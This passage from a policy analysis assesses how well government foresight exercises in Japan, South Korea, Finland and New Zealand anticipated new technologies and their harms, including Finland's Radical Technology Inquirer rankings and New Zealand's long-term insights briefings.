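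Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which she considers generally unsuited to predicting discontinuous advances. A Delphi survey reports the median and encourages people with unusual views to move towards it, so the result leaves out the views of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. This is a serious limitation for a government that wants warning of disruption, because those views may be the most useful.

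Some forecasts also failed because a different technology displaced the one they relied on. The fifth survey forecast that by 2004 an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, would reach almost every country. The panels marked this as unrealised because an alternative technology had arrived, presumably the internet. Experts were better at predicting what people would want to do than which technology would let them do it. They expected the established technology to continue and missed its replacement, even though earlier surveys had described many of the services that the internet would provide. In 1971, for instance, experts forecast a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980.

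These examples fit the common view that experts forecast gradual change better than disruptive change, but they cannot be used to measure the difference. Neither NISTEP nor KISTEP sorted its topics by how disruptive they were.

Horizon scanning should do better with surprises, since scanners look for developments that few people have noticed. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) tested this by reviewing the first global conservation horizon scan, which in 2009 picked 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect biodiversity. The review found that five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely prominent or had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

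The strict success rate is one in three. Including the moderate cases raises it to 73%, almost the same as the combined rates in the Delphi surveys and for much the same reason. One in three is arguably more impressive, because the scanners deliberately chose obscure issues, and identifying microplastics alone might justify the exercise. But 15 issues are too few to support a general rate, and members of the scanning team carried out the review. The review also covered only the issues on the list, so it could not show what the scan had missed.

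### Forecasting a technology without forecasting its harm

Nearly all of the government forecasts that have been scored are about whether or when a technology would arrive. Yokoo's examples of successful forecasts about network services include electronic libraries, shared virtual spaces and direct access to foreign databanks, but none mentions fraud, surveillance or any other harm, so none would count as a warning. A survey could be right about the arrival of every technology it covers and still leave a government unprepared for their effects.

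South Korea has partly filled this gap. In the fourth survey, KISTEP asked experts for the first time whether widespread use of each technology might have unintended harmful effects on society, culture or the environment. The technologies that caused relatively high concern included gene therapy for fetuses, genetically modified fish and a "life log" that would store a person's whole life in sound and images. KISTEP then wrote scenarios describing the good and bad effects of six of them. The legal duty to forecast was not enough by itself to make KISTEP ask about harms, because the third survey, also conducted under the Act, did not include the question.

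The Act covers the effects of technology in a separate article, "Evaluation on Impacts and Standards of Technology". Every year South Korea assesses the harms and benefits of a technology, which it chooses partly from the forecasting survey's list. Subjects have included big data in 2012 and 3D printing in 2013. The survey can therefore serve as a first filter before the closer study of risks, though a technology missing from the list is less likely to get that study.

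Whoever scores the fourth survey can check the experts' answers about harm as well as their predicted arrival dates, to see whether the technologies that worried them in 2012 were the ones that later caused harm.

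## Did Finland's Committee for the Future pick the right technologies?

Most of the technologies that Finland's Committee for the Future ranked highest in 2013 kept advancing, and on average they advanced faster than those it ranked lower. But this assessment was made by one of the list's own authors, less than three years later. The 2013 list also had no entry for gene editing or general AI. Because the committee was looking mainly for opportunities, it rarely warned of risks, even from the technologies it picked well.

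### How the committee ranked 100 technologies

Ville Vähämäki, the member of parliament who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies, wanted a tool that could rank emerging technologies and pick up new ones at each update. Three foresight researchers, Risto Linturi, Osmo Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist, built one, the Radical Technology Inquirer. The committee published their report in Finnish in September 2013. An updated English edition, *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), explains the method.

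The researchers first gathered news of technical breakthroughs through a Facebook group, where members posted links and argued about them. By the summer of 2014 the group had about 600 members, of whom about 100 had suggested sources. From this and other public material the researchers chose 100 "radical technological solutions". Most were clusters of technologies aimed at the same problem, such as "rapidly cheapening solar energy". To qualify, a solution had to rest on a principle already published in a peer-reviewed journal. Some version of it had to be on the market by 2020, and there had to be reasons to expect vast global use by 2030. Those two dates make the list easier to check than most foresight reports.

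The researchers then defined 20 areas of social need, such as passenger transport, food, healthcare and democracy, and called them global value-producing networks. The three authors and the committee's permanent expert, Olli Hietanen, met to score each technology's potential contribution to each area as 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. A 3 could mean benefits to Finland worth tens of millions of euros, and a 10 could mean more than a billion. A 20 meant that the change they expected in that area could not happen without the technology. They made 2,000 of these judgments, and Linturi and Kuusi made 500 more about how ready each technology was and how well placed Finland was to profit from it.

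The ranking came from multiplying impact by readiness:

promise = total impact × (2 × maturity + scientific interest + development activity + Finnish know-how + Finnish market access)

Maturity scores ran from 1, for an idea supported only by a scientific paper, to 4, for a product in a growing market. Scientific interest could add as many as 2 points, development activity 1, Finnish know-how 1 and Finnish market access 3. A separate global ranking left out Finnish know-how and market access.

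In an invented example, two technologies each have a total impact of 40. One is already on sale and scores the maximum on everything else, so its promise is 40 × 15 = 600. The other exists only in scientific papers. Researchers are very interested in it, but it scores nothing on the last three terms, so its promise is 40 × 4 = 160. Its impact would have to be 150 for the two to tie. Scoring technologies this way makes sense for a government deciding what to invest in soon. It is less suitable for early warning, because an immature technology with a large potential impact may be what a government needs to hear about.

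### The 2016 follow-up

Linturi (2016), in *Technological change 2013–2016*, checked how the 100 technologies had developed. By then the Facebook group had 1,660 members, who had posted about a thousand news items since the original report. Linturi rated each technology's progress on what appears to be a five-point scale, shown as plus signs. Of the 25 top-ranked technologies, 18 had made significant progress, and the average rating fell steadily down the ranking:

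| Rank in 2013 | Average progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

In the foreword, Vähämäki treats this as the key result and calls the method one of the world's best for anticipating technology, "if not the best".

The pattern is probably not due to chance. Of the fourteen technologies with five plus signs in Linturi's lists of the fastest advancers, ten came from the top quarter of the ranking. If rank were unrelated to the ratings, the probability of ten or more coming from the top quarter would be less than 1 in 2,000.

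It is harder to tell why the ranking worked. The formula gave higher scores to technologies that were close to market and had companies developing them, and such technologies are likely to progress over the next couple of years anyway. Linturi accepts that this makes the result partly unsurprising, but also credits the top technologies' wide range of uses, since a technology blocked by powerful interests in one industry can still advance in another. *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a 2022 paper on the method by Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, suggests that demand from many industries also makes investment larger and steadier, but does not test this. A first test would be to rank the 100 technologies by their 2013 maturity alone. If that predicted progress just as well, the 2,000 judgments about impact added nothing to the forecast.

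The people involved also had a stake in the answer, because all four people who had scored the technologies in 2013 helped to produce or oversee the follow-up. Linturi had co-written the original list, and Kuusi, Ahlqvist and Hietanen sat on the follow-up's steering group. Linturi and Hietanen also moderated the Facebook group that supplied the evidence. Its members posted whatever caught their attention, so a fashionable technology could seem to advance faster just because more people were writing about it. Linturi found some advances that the group had missed, and observed that services that grow gradually often make the news only once they have become important.

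The follow-up came about two and a half years after the original list, though the list was meant to identify changes up to 2030. The success rate of 18 in 25, or 72%, is close to the roughly 70% from the Japanese and South Korean surveys, but the Finnish standard was much lower. The Finnish follow-up counted a technology as a success if it had advanced, while the Asian assessors required it to have at least partly arrived. Linturi also did not compare the list with what Finnish ministries had identified by 2013, so the result cannot show that the committee was ahead of them.

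### Six of the entries a decade later

A better test is to see what became of the technologies. The table lists three that the committee ranked high and three that it ranked low. Six hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate a success rate, but they show what kind of mistakes the committee made in its ranking.

| Technology | Finnish rank | Global rank | Situation by 2025 | Was the rank about right? |
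|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality glasses | 3 | 4 | On sale, but not in wide use | Too high so far |
| Self-driving cars | 7 | 10 | Commercial taxis in some cities | Yes, but change came later than expected |
| Rapidly cheapening solar energy | 12 | 11 | A major source of electricity | Yes |
| Quantum computers | 88 | 85 | Available to rent, with few practical uses | Yes for use, doubtful for risk |
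| Cultured meat and meat-like plant protein | 96 | 98 | Cultured meat legal in a few countries, with tiny sales | Yes for cultured meat |
| Vacuum trains | 99 | 97 | No passenger line | Yes |

Solar energy is the clearest success. The world had roughly 140 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2013 and about 2,000 by the end of 2024, as panels became far cheaper. Linturi and his colleagues were not the only ones to expect growth, but many official energy forecasts of the time projected much less.

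Linturi and colleagues were right that self-driving cars would advance but too optimistic about how quickly. They reported that experts and manufacturers expected the technology to be ready for mass production by 2020. In October of that year, Google's sister company Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, which barely met the list's requirement that a version be on the market by 2020. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few American cities. Finland was still far from the report's vision of about a million shared robot cars replacing most of its nearly three million private ones.

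Augmented reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view, did worse. In 2016 Linturi gave them five plus signs and said they were on the threshold of a "very broad market breakthrough". Microsoft stopped making its HoloLens 2 headset in 2024, and Meta began selling ordinary-looking glasses with a small display only in September 2025. The glasses may still become common by 2030, so it is too early to count them as a false alarm, but the breakthrough had not come after nine years.

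The committee ranked vacuum trains, which would run through airless tubes, almost last in 2013. In the follow-up they received four plus signs for progress because a company was building a test track in California. Hyperloop One, one of the best-known companies in the field, closed at the end of 2023 without building a passenger line. The original low rank predicted this better than the progress rating did, which suggests that the follow-up partly measured publicity.

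Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, met the 2020 deadline when Singapore approved its sale that December. The United States approved it in 2023, but Italy banned it the same year, and sales remained tiny everywhere. The low rank was sensible for cultured meat, but the same entry covered plant-based substitutes, which have sold far better.

Quantum computers show why a good investment ranking can be a poor guide to danger. Companies already rent out time on them, but by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly shown one able to break the encryption in everyday use, so a rank of 88 was fair as a judgment of their usefulness. However, an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them once a powerful enough machine exists. The American standards agency NIST therefore published replacement encryption methods in August 2024, and governments have begun the slow work of adopting them.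 Governments have to act on this risk years before such a machine exists, but the Inquirer's formula gives a technology a lower rank if it does not work yet.

### What the 2013 list left out

None of the 100 titles mentions gene editing, which alters DNA at a chosen place. The closest entries cover DNA sequencing, which only reads genes, and drugs or materials made with genetically modified organisms. Scientists had described the editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012 and used it in human cells by January 2013, so the technique met the list's scientific requirement. Linturi and colleagues mention zinc-finger nucleases, an older editing tool, in their discussion of food, but only as a way to compare modified crops with conventional ones and perhaps calm public fears. Leaving out gene editing was a miss, because the evidence was in major journals months before the report came out.

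Linturi corrected it in 2016 by recommending that the sequencing entry also cover editing. The follow-up reports that researchers had received CRISPR-Cas9 about 23,000 times, and that the technique was inexpensive, accurate and easy to use. It also links to news about an international summit on gene editing and "designer babies". In November 2018, more than two years after the update, a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, the most notorious misuse of the technology. But the update can hardly be called a warning, since Linturi's own description of the technology mentions no harm.

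Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, did not exist in 2013, so the committee could not have listed them by name. It did list pattern recognition (ranked 27th), speech recognition and translation (34th) and software that recognises emotions (42nd). These AI technologies had fairly narrow uses, and no entry covered a system that could do many kinds of task.

In 2016 Linturi proposed fifteen new entries, including "General AI", blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin) and the "verbot", a communicative robot that can hold a conversation or write. The verbot was an impressive choice, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. However, Linturi wrote only that such robots were becoming increasingly common, and that artificial intelligence was moving towards "more and more important applications". He named no harm for either, and did not mention that verbots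 might help fraudsters or replace office workers. Nothing in the proposal set the two apart from its other entries, which included indoor farming under LED lamps and new kinds of water transport.

The revisions also make the committee's accuracy harder to measure. Linturi proposed dropping some technologies because they were progressing slowly, and others because they had already broken through. This keeps the list useful, but dropping the slow ones also removes likely false alarms. Anyone measuring accuracy should therefore keep following the original 100 technologies.

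### Were there any warnings among the opportunities?

Despite the report's title, Linturi and colleagues discuss the threats that new technology could bring in each of the 20 areas of social need. They usually do so in a few sentences, after several paragraphs on savings and new services.

Some of these passages are specific enough to count as warnings. The Finnish report says that easier local manufacturing would let people print deliberately harmful objects, including dangerous substances and biological materials. For guns, this warning was late, because an American group had published plans for a printable plastic gun in May 2013, four months before the report. The report also names terrorism and vandalism as the most significant threat from remote-controlled devices, including flying ones. That warning was correct, though the threat was fairly easy to foresee. By late 2016, Islamic State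 was attacking troops in Iraq with small commercial drones.

Other passages describe ordinary side effects. Driverless cars could increase traffic if society did not prepare for them, automated deliveries could give the whole country a single point of failure, and online learning might weaken people's sense of belonging to a shared culture. The section on food, by contrast, combines threats with the problems of the transition and mostly discusses the public's "prejudices and fears", so it presents public concern about the technology as the main danger.

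None of this affected the ranking, because the impact score measured the value a technology could add and deducted nothing for harm. The ranked list put self-driving cars seventh and drones 39th without showing that either could hurt anyone. In its fourth survey, completed in 2012, South Korea had at least asked experts which technologies might do harm. The Finnish evaluators could have added a column for possible harm to their table with little extra work.

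Linturi recognised part of the problem in 2016, when he recommended describing threats and opportunities separately for each area and warned that technological development "does not automatically lead to a positive result". The ratings in the follow-up still covered only progress.

### The 2018 edition

The committee published a second full list in 2018, looking ahead to 2037. In the preface to Linturi and Kuusi (2018), *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, Vähämäki calls the book "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". The committee dropped the part of the method on Finnish export markets and instead consulted ministries, trade unions and research institutes about the effects on society. It also asked for 100 legal changes that would make the technologies easier to adopt, and for 100 professions of the future, though the researchers found 200.

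The evidence was broader than in 2013. According to Linturi and colleagues, 213 people supplied the 1,600 sources behind the final report, and 88 experts tested the results in 12 workshops. The authors replaced the four maturity levels with seven and multiplied total impact by maturity alone. They also gave a reason for each link between a technology and an area of social need. They suggested, for example, that speech technology could matter to logistics because a delivery robot could talk to customers and act as a shop.

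This edition dealt better with harm because the scores could reflect any large change, including changes most people would consider bad. It also outlined both threats and benefits for each of the 20 areas. But a high score no longer showed whether a technology was promising or dangerous, so readers had to check the written reason for it.

The new scoring still favoured technologies with many uses. Linturi and colleagues designed it with the internet of 1993 in mind, which was immature and not yet critical to anything, but would have earned a few points in most areas and a high total. This is a strength of the method, because general-purpose technologies are easy to underestimate if each ministry considers only its own field. But it puts technologies that matter mainly in one field at a disadvantage, as the team's comparison of two entries shows. Cloud computing scored 57 for impact and the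 maximum of 7 for maturity, giving 399. Curing and preventing dementia scored 44 for impact, including the maximum of 20 for health, but only 3 for maturity, giving 132. A technology that could do terrible damage in a single field would be at the same disadvantage.

Two people, Linturi and Kuusi, assigned the final scores. They acknowledge this as a limitation, but point out that separate expert panels might not mean the same thing by a score of 5. In describing the follow-up, they also mention "some clear misses" in the 2013 results. An outside evaluator with the original scores could determine how many misses there were and whether the method did better than simply ranking technologies by maturity.

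### From rejecting AI to relying on it

In the 2022 paper, Linturi and colleagues considered using artificial intelligence for some of the time-consuming scoring, but rejected the idea because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs and even weaker at imagining new ways to meet them. By then the committee had questioned a language model at a hearing. So people who had proposed tracking general AI and conversational robots in 2016 still underestimated, six years later, how soon such systems would be useful in their own work.

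The committee changed course within two years. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a history of the project, dates the first trial of generative AI to 2024. The trial covered only humanoid robots. EPTA's *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (2025) describes the resulting 272-page report as a test of the method as well as a study of the robots. During the trial, AI systems became good enough to search for new technologies too, so the next project used them in most steps.

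Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) present the resulting third full list in *Societal transformations 2026 – 2045*, again covering 100 technologies and 20 areas of social need. The report has a summary of about 90 pages and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which the team wrote primarily for AI systems to read. Linturi has shared a customised version of ChatGPT that answers questions about the appendices, though the team cautions that the quality of the answers depends on the model.

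It is too soon to judge the forecasts, but the publication should make them easier to check than the earlier ones. The appendices include the sources, a maturity assessment for each technology and the scoring criteria, so anyone can repeat the exercise in 2036. Using AI creates a new problem, because two foresight offices that put similar questions to similar models may get similar lists. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence about the future than agreement between separate groups of experts. The committee also has not moved far towards independent evaluation. Maria Höyssä co-wrote the 2026 edition, and the committee's minutes from April 2026 list her as its permanent expert.

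### Has the work influenced anyone?

The committee's own publications make large claims about its influence. Linturi wrote in 2016 that many little-known topics from the first report had since "progressed in the government", in some cases leading to regulatory changes that opened new markets. His summary does not name the changes or show that the report caused them. Other countries were also rewriting their rules on drones and driverless cars at the time, so some of the changes would probably have happened without the report.

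The evidence that people used the reports is stronger. Linturi and colleagues report that the City of Helsinki drew on the 2018 edition for its long-term planning, and that hundreds of mostly Finnish articles, theses and studies have cited or discussed it. The European Commission began a project in 2017 to adapt the method for Europe. Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked the committee whether it had considered gene technology since 2018, which led to a 2020 report on the subject. The first list had missed the technology's importance. Other examples are weaker. According to the 2016 follow-up, a report for the innovation fund Sitra used the 2013 list as its main source of technologies, but Linturi wrote the Sitra report too.

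Independent researchers give less reason for confidence. The committee's effect on ministers is hard to trace because its resolutions, as Koskimaa and Raunio described, are vague. The OECD's 2022 study of anticipatory governance in Finland found that the country had a well-developed foresight system but that the government as a whole made too little use of the results in its decisions.

When the reports had influence, they probably encouraged adopting a technology more often than guarding against it. Vähämäki wanted the 2013 list to help parliament prepare legislation and research funding early, and the 2018 edition looked for laws that would speed adoption. More recently, the committee has spoken more directly about danger. In a 2026 plenary speech recorded by the Parliament of Finland, the member presenting the committee's report warned that AI could increase inequality, unsettle the labour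 market and enable hostile influence, and called preparation urgent. But this warning came more than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

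## What did New Zealand's departmental briefings warn about?

New Zealand's departments seldom used their long-term insights briefings to warn about technology. They published at least 32 briefings in two rounds between September 2021 and mid-2026. Judging by their titles, eight were about technology, and none of those eight presented it mainly as a danger. No title mentioned artificial intelligence. In June 2026 a new law ended the departmental briefings and left the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) to write a single briefing.

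### What the departments chose to write about

The Public Service Commission's official list, *Published briefings* (2026), has 19 briefings from the first round, dated September 2021 to August 2023, and 12 from the second, dated August 2025 to February 2026. In *OIA 2026/14*, a July 2026 message to the commission, staff of the McGuinness Institute, a think tank, reported that the list was missing Inland Revenue's new briefing on the tax system, which brings the second round to 13.

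A title shows what a department set out to study, though not every warning in its pages. These eight titles were about technology:

| Published | Department | Subject | How the title presents the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Transport | Automated vehicles | Neutral |
| November 2022 | Business, Innovation and Employment | Blockchain, with purpose-led business | Neutral |
| November 2022 | Internal Affairs | Technology for community participation | As a benefit |
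| March 2023 | Conservation, with Land Information | Emerging technologies for biodiversity | As a benefit |
| August 2023 | Health | Precision health | "Opportunities and challenges" |
| December 2025 | Culture and Heritage | Culture in the digital age | Neutral |
| February 2026 | Defence | New technology and defence capabilities | Neutral |
| February 2026 | Corrections | Emerging technology in the corrections system | As a benefit |

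Three other cases are debatable, and including them would raise the total to 11 of 32. Stats NZ and the Ministry for Pacific Peoples wrote about data, and the Serious Fraud Office wrote about new trends in detecting fraud and corruption. Of those 11, only the Serious Fraud Office's briefing started from a harm, and that harm was fraud rather than a technology. Only the transport and business ministries singled out one technology by name.

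Departments did write about risks outside technology. In March 2023, DPMC and eight other agencies published a briefing on national security risks, and in November 2025, DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment published one on resilience to hazards. DPMC, which now has sole responsibility for the briefings, helped write only these two and chose a risk as the subject both times.

The timing of the first round limited how much the briefings could warn about general-purpose AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, departments had published six of the first 19 briefings. They published the other 13 over the next nine months, too soon for most departments to change a subject on which they had already consulted the public. The second round is harder to excuse, because no department made AI its subject even though the first briefings appeared almost three years after ChatGPT. Departments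 may have thought AI belonged in the government's separate AI policy papers.

### How many briefings mentioned AI?

The briefings' titles do not show how many departments discussed AI. In May 2025 the McGuinness Institute loaded the 19 first-round briefings into NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about documents, and asked which departments discussed "the specific term AI". The Institute's *Supporting screenshots for LTIBs to support Think Piece 43* (2025) shows that the tool listed the Public Service Commission, Internal Affairs, Conservation, Stats NZ, Primary Industries and Health.

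The institute marked this data "not verified", and there are good reasons not to rely on it. The list leaves out the business ministry, possibly because its briefing spells out "artificial intelligence" in full. It also leaves out the transport ministry, even though the tool's answer to another question described AI as a topic in connection with automated vehicles. When the institute asked about the word "poverty", the tool found it in the main text of none of the briefings, although the business ministry used it twice in its opening chapter.

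Adding the business ministry makes seven departments, and the transport ministry would probably make eight. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many departments warned about AI, since a department could mention AI only to praise it. According to the tool, the briefings presented AI as a way to automate tasks, personalise services and analyse large amounts of data, but also raised the risk that poor or biased data would lead to bad decisions and reinforce inequality. If that is accurate, some departments did warn about AI, but their concern was a familiar one about software that sorts and predicts. The tool's summary includes nothing about machines that write, talk or imitate people.

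The tool also listed the seven risks that came up most often across the briefings. The list included climate change, terrorism, the ageing population, disinformation and cyber attacks. The last two depend on technology, but neither is specific enough to count as a warning about a particular technology.

### Why the business ministry chose blockchain

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) came closest to what might be expected from a duty to look ahead, because it deliberately looked for a technology that could change the economy. In July 2021 it asked the public about a proposed subject, the future of business, and possible areas of focus. According to MBIE, the replies helped it narrow the briefing to two trends, purpose-led business (companies that pursue social aims as well as profit) and blockchain (the shared ledger behind Bitcoin).

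MBIE consulted again on a draft in May 2022. It released the final version on 1 November, according to the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *MBIE publishes insights on future of business*. The work took about sixteen months from the first consultation, and more than 200 people and organisations contributed.

In the foreword to MBIE's *The future of business for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2022), the ministry's head, Carolyn Tremain, described blockchain as "a new, possibly disruptive technology that not many people understand". That is a sensible reason to choose a subject, but large language models also fitted the description in July 2021. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers a year earlier, and few people outside the field had used such a model. Bitcoin set price records in April and November 2021, and asking the public what to study tends to favour technologies already in the news,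 much as the Finnish committee's Facebook group favoured whatever its members were reading about.

The main forecast was that blockchain "will probably become more embedded" in New Zealand's businesses and systems over the next ten years, as one option among several kinds of shared ledger. MBIE expected it to support new forms of organisation, including ones that members run jointly through software instead of through managers. MBIE offered the government three broad choices: keep its existing regulatory role, help people learn about blockchain, or enable the best use of it. None of these options was to restrict blockchain, although MBIE wrote that regulation would have to deal with risks as well as opportunities.

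MBIE identified no harm in this forecast, so it is not a warning. It is also very hard to get wrong, because MBIE did not say how many businesses used blockchain in 2022 or how many would have to use it by 2032. A modest rise in almost any industry would make the technology "more embedded". At least for purpose-led business, MBIE did separate what was probable from what was possible. It expected steady growth but also allowed for a rapid increase or a decline. That range is useful for planning, but few outcomes would show the forecast to be wrong.

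MBIE's briefing came out 29 days before ChatGPT. A diagram of global trends near the start of the briefing listed artificial intelligence, blockchain and the internet of things as technologies "starting to be applied to help solve big challenges". The diagram also covered changes in skills and work, but did not connect them to AI.

### What happened to blockchain afterwards

MBIE had identified finance and supply chains as areas of growing use, and both suffered setbacks before the month was over. On 11 November 2022 FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy. Six days later the Australian Securities Exchange halted a long-delayed plan to settle share trades with blockchain and wrote off about A$250 million. On 29 November the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced they would close TradeLens, a blockchain platform for tracking containers, because too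 few companies in the industry had been willing to work together on it.

New Zealanders also lost money when Dasset, a local cryptocurrency exchange, went into liquidation in August 2023 and customers could not withdraw their funds. In July 2025 the government announced plans to ban cryptocurrency cash machines, which criminals were using to launder money. A 2022 briefing that named exchange failures and money laundering as the main dangers would have been more useful than a forecast of growth, even though it would not have been the first to do so. A hack had already destroyed the Christchurch exchange Cryptopia in 2019.

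The use of blockchain in finance later recovered. American regulators approved investment funds that hold bitcoin in January 2024. The value of stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, to about US$300 billion. Blockchain has therefore become more embedded in finance, one of the two areas MBIE named, but there is much less sign of it in the other. The forecast runs until 2032 and will probably come true on a generous reading. The choice of subject looks worse, since AI has already changed far more businesses than blockchain has.

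### Automated vehicles, eight years after the first plan

The transport ministry's August 2022 briefing on automated vehicles is the best case for comparing a New Zealand briefing with ordinary policy work, because the ministry had already dealt with the technology for years.

By then the ministry had been working on driverless vehicles for about eight years. In a 2014 action plan for transport technology, it undertook to clarify the law on testing them, including who would be liable. It later told prospective testers that New Zealand law did not explicitly require a driver to be present, and a company began trials of a driverless shuttle at Christchurch Airport in 2017. If the 2014 concern about liability counts as a warning, the briefing's relative lead is about minus eight years. The 2014 plan arguably did not name a harm, but ordinary policy was well ahead of the briefing even if the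 comparison starts with the trials.

The briefing was also late compared with events abroad. An Uber self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona more than four years earlier, in March 2018, and Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since October 2020.

The briefing looks more timely when compared with events in New Zealand. No company was running a commercial driverless taxi service there by the end of 2025, though Tesla had begun offering its supervised driving software to New Zealand owners that September. Any warning in the briefing about local effects, such as more traffic or fewer driving jobs, therefore still came before the change it described. New Zealand often adopts technology after larger countries, so its officials can give useful warnings without being the first in the world to see a problem. This advantage is smaller for software, which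 can be available in New Zealand the day it is released.

*Moving people in 2055*, the ministry's second briefing, from August 2025, has a wider scope than the first. It covers thirty years, and there is no particular technology in its title.

### Defence, prisons and fraud in the second round

Three second-round briefings covered fields where new technology can do serious harm. None of their titles is specific enough to be a warning, and how each department framed its question affected what it was likely to find.

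The Department of Corrections asked how new and emerging technology could "improve the efficiency and effectiveness" of the corrections system by 2050. The answer to such a question is likely to be a list of benefits. The obvious danger, biased algorithms, was already well known. The department has long used a computer model to estimate how likely offenders are to be convicted again. A Māori claimant argued that the assessments were biased, and the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, reported on the complaint in 2005. Anything the department wrote about biased algorithms in February 2026 therefore came some twenty years after a warning from elsewhere in government.

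The Ministry of Defence asked how technology was likely to influence the country's military capabilities "beyond 2035". The question allows for threats as well as benefits, since other countries will have the same technology, but it concerns a period at least nine years away. Cheap drones had transformed the fighting in Ukraine well before the briefing came out, so a timely warning about them would have had to cover the years before 2035 too.

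In its October 2025 briefing, the Serious Fraud Office promised to help New Zealand stay "ahead of the curve" in detecting fraud and corruption. By then, criminals were already using AI to impersonate executives. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about US$25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to pose as senior colleagues. As early as 2019, fraudsters had reportedly cloned an executive's voice to steal from a British energy company. The office could still usefully warn New Zealand companies to expect such calls, but it was too late to be among the first to identify the risk.

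### The official review of the first round

DPMC's 2023 *System-wide review of the process for the first round* covers how departments did the work. Like most evaluations of foresight, it doesn't assess whether they identified the right risks, but it does explain why so few of the briefings could give a precise warning.

Most of the 19 briefings relied on qualitative analysis. A department can describe a danger well without numbers, but it will struggle to say how likely or how large the danger is, or what would show that it had arrived. Only a minority of the briefings analysed policy options and their advantages and disadvantages, which the Act permitted but did not require.

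Consultation was just as uneven. One exercise drew 2,800 responses and another fewer than 30. Departments without established networks struggled to reach the public, and some did not explain how the responses had affected the final text. A consultation with fewer than 30 responses is unlikely to reach someone who has noticed a technology that officials have missed.

DPMC grouped the subjects under five themes: demographic change, land use, wellbeing, data and public participation in government. Technology was not one of them. The briefings' time horizons ranged from 10 to 40 years. Departments commonly found it hard to stop thinking about day-to-day work, and some struggled to decide how broad their subject should be.

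A parliamentary committee had asked for the briefings by 30 June 2022, but according to the official list, only the Treasury and the Public Service Commission published theirs in time. Covid-19 and Cyclone Gabrielle, which hit the North Island in February 2023, took staff away from the briefings. Select committees then found their 90-day reporting limit too short.

The review also recorded benefits. Departments learned futures methods, worked together and examined subjects that might otherwise have been neglected. Some changed their work programmes as a result. Most were pleased with parliament's scrutiny. DPMC suggested agreeing on topics more centrally and ending compulsory consultation on the subject of each briefing, but did not propose abolishing the departmental briefings.

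### The government's case for a single briefing

The proposal to abolish the briefings came from the chief executives who had to write them. Early in 2025 they told the new Minister for the Public Service, Judith Collins, that the duty used up resources without delivering benefits. Officials repeated the complaint in advice that the Public Service Commission later released in *Information request regarding proposed changes to the Public Service Act 2020* (2025). Collins had invited chief executives to suggest amendments, and the commission's *Draft papers and advice* (2025) shows that officials worked the suggestions into their proposals.

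The officials warned that without the duty, departments might not think strategically about the long term at all, and that New Zealand's reputation might suffer because similar countries promote foresight as a mark of good government. They considered the risk smaller where another law already required a long-term report, as with the Treasury's fiscal statement. They gave Collins two alternatives: one central briefing, or no legal requirement but continued encouragement from DPMC.

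Collins chose the central briefing. Her Cabinet paper, released as the Public Service Commission's *Amendments to Public Service Act 2020* (2025), argued that the Act specified the process in too much detail, that the briefings overlapped, and that departments should think about the long term as part of their everyday work instead of every three years. The paper described the briefings as covering each agency's future "operating environment", which made them easier to dismiss as internal paperwork. The law gave them the broader purpose of informing the public about risks to New Zealand and its society.

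The complaint about overlap has some support. In the first round, the Public Service Commission and Internal Affairs both wrote about public participation, five months apart. In December 2025, the Ministry of Justice and the Crown Law Office published separate briefings on the future of the courts, with nearly identical titles. But overlap can be useful, since a warning is more credible when two departments arrive at it independently.

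The cost argument is harder to assess because the government published no figure with it. The Public Service Commission's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) left the briefings out of its detailed analysis because the Ministry for Regulation had exempted proposals that it thought would have little or no effect outside government. The statement described the whole reform package's financial effects on departments as small and unquantified. It also recorded that departments disagreed about the briefings and that some wanted to keep the existing provisions, so the chief executives' complaint to the minister was not the view of every department.

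### The objections

The government announced its plans in April 2025, and the bill had its first reading in July. The committee that examined the bill received 94 submissions, 68 opposed and five in support. These figures overstate the opposition to the single briefing, because the bill also removed duties on diversity and pay equity and changed how the government appoints chief executives.

David Wilson, the Clerk of the House and parliament's senior official, made the most specific objection. According to *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025), from the public broadcaster RNZ, he told the committee that almost every select committee received a briefing in its own field and could use it to question a department about the long term. Most would lose that opportunity if there were only a single briefing. He accepted that the process needed better coordination, and proposed that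 departments keep the duty to produce briefings while DPMC gained the power to organise the process. Tim Costley, a government MP, asked whether the Clerk's office should devote time to commenting on bills, and Wilson answered that it took very little time.

The Taxpayers' Union, which usually campaigns for lower public spending, also supported a middle course. In its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings*, the group warned that full centralisation would concentrate control and reduce the range of insights. It suggested that departments in the same sector write briefings together, with DPMC coordinating them. This would have dealt with most of the overlap and some of the cost.

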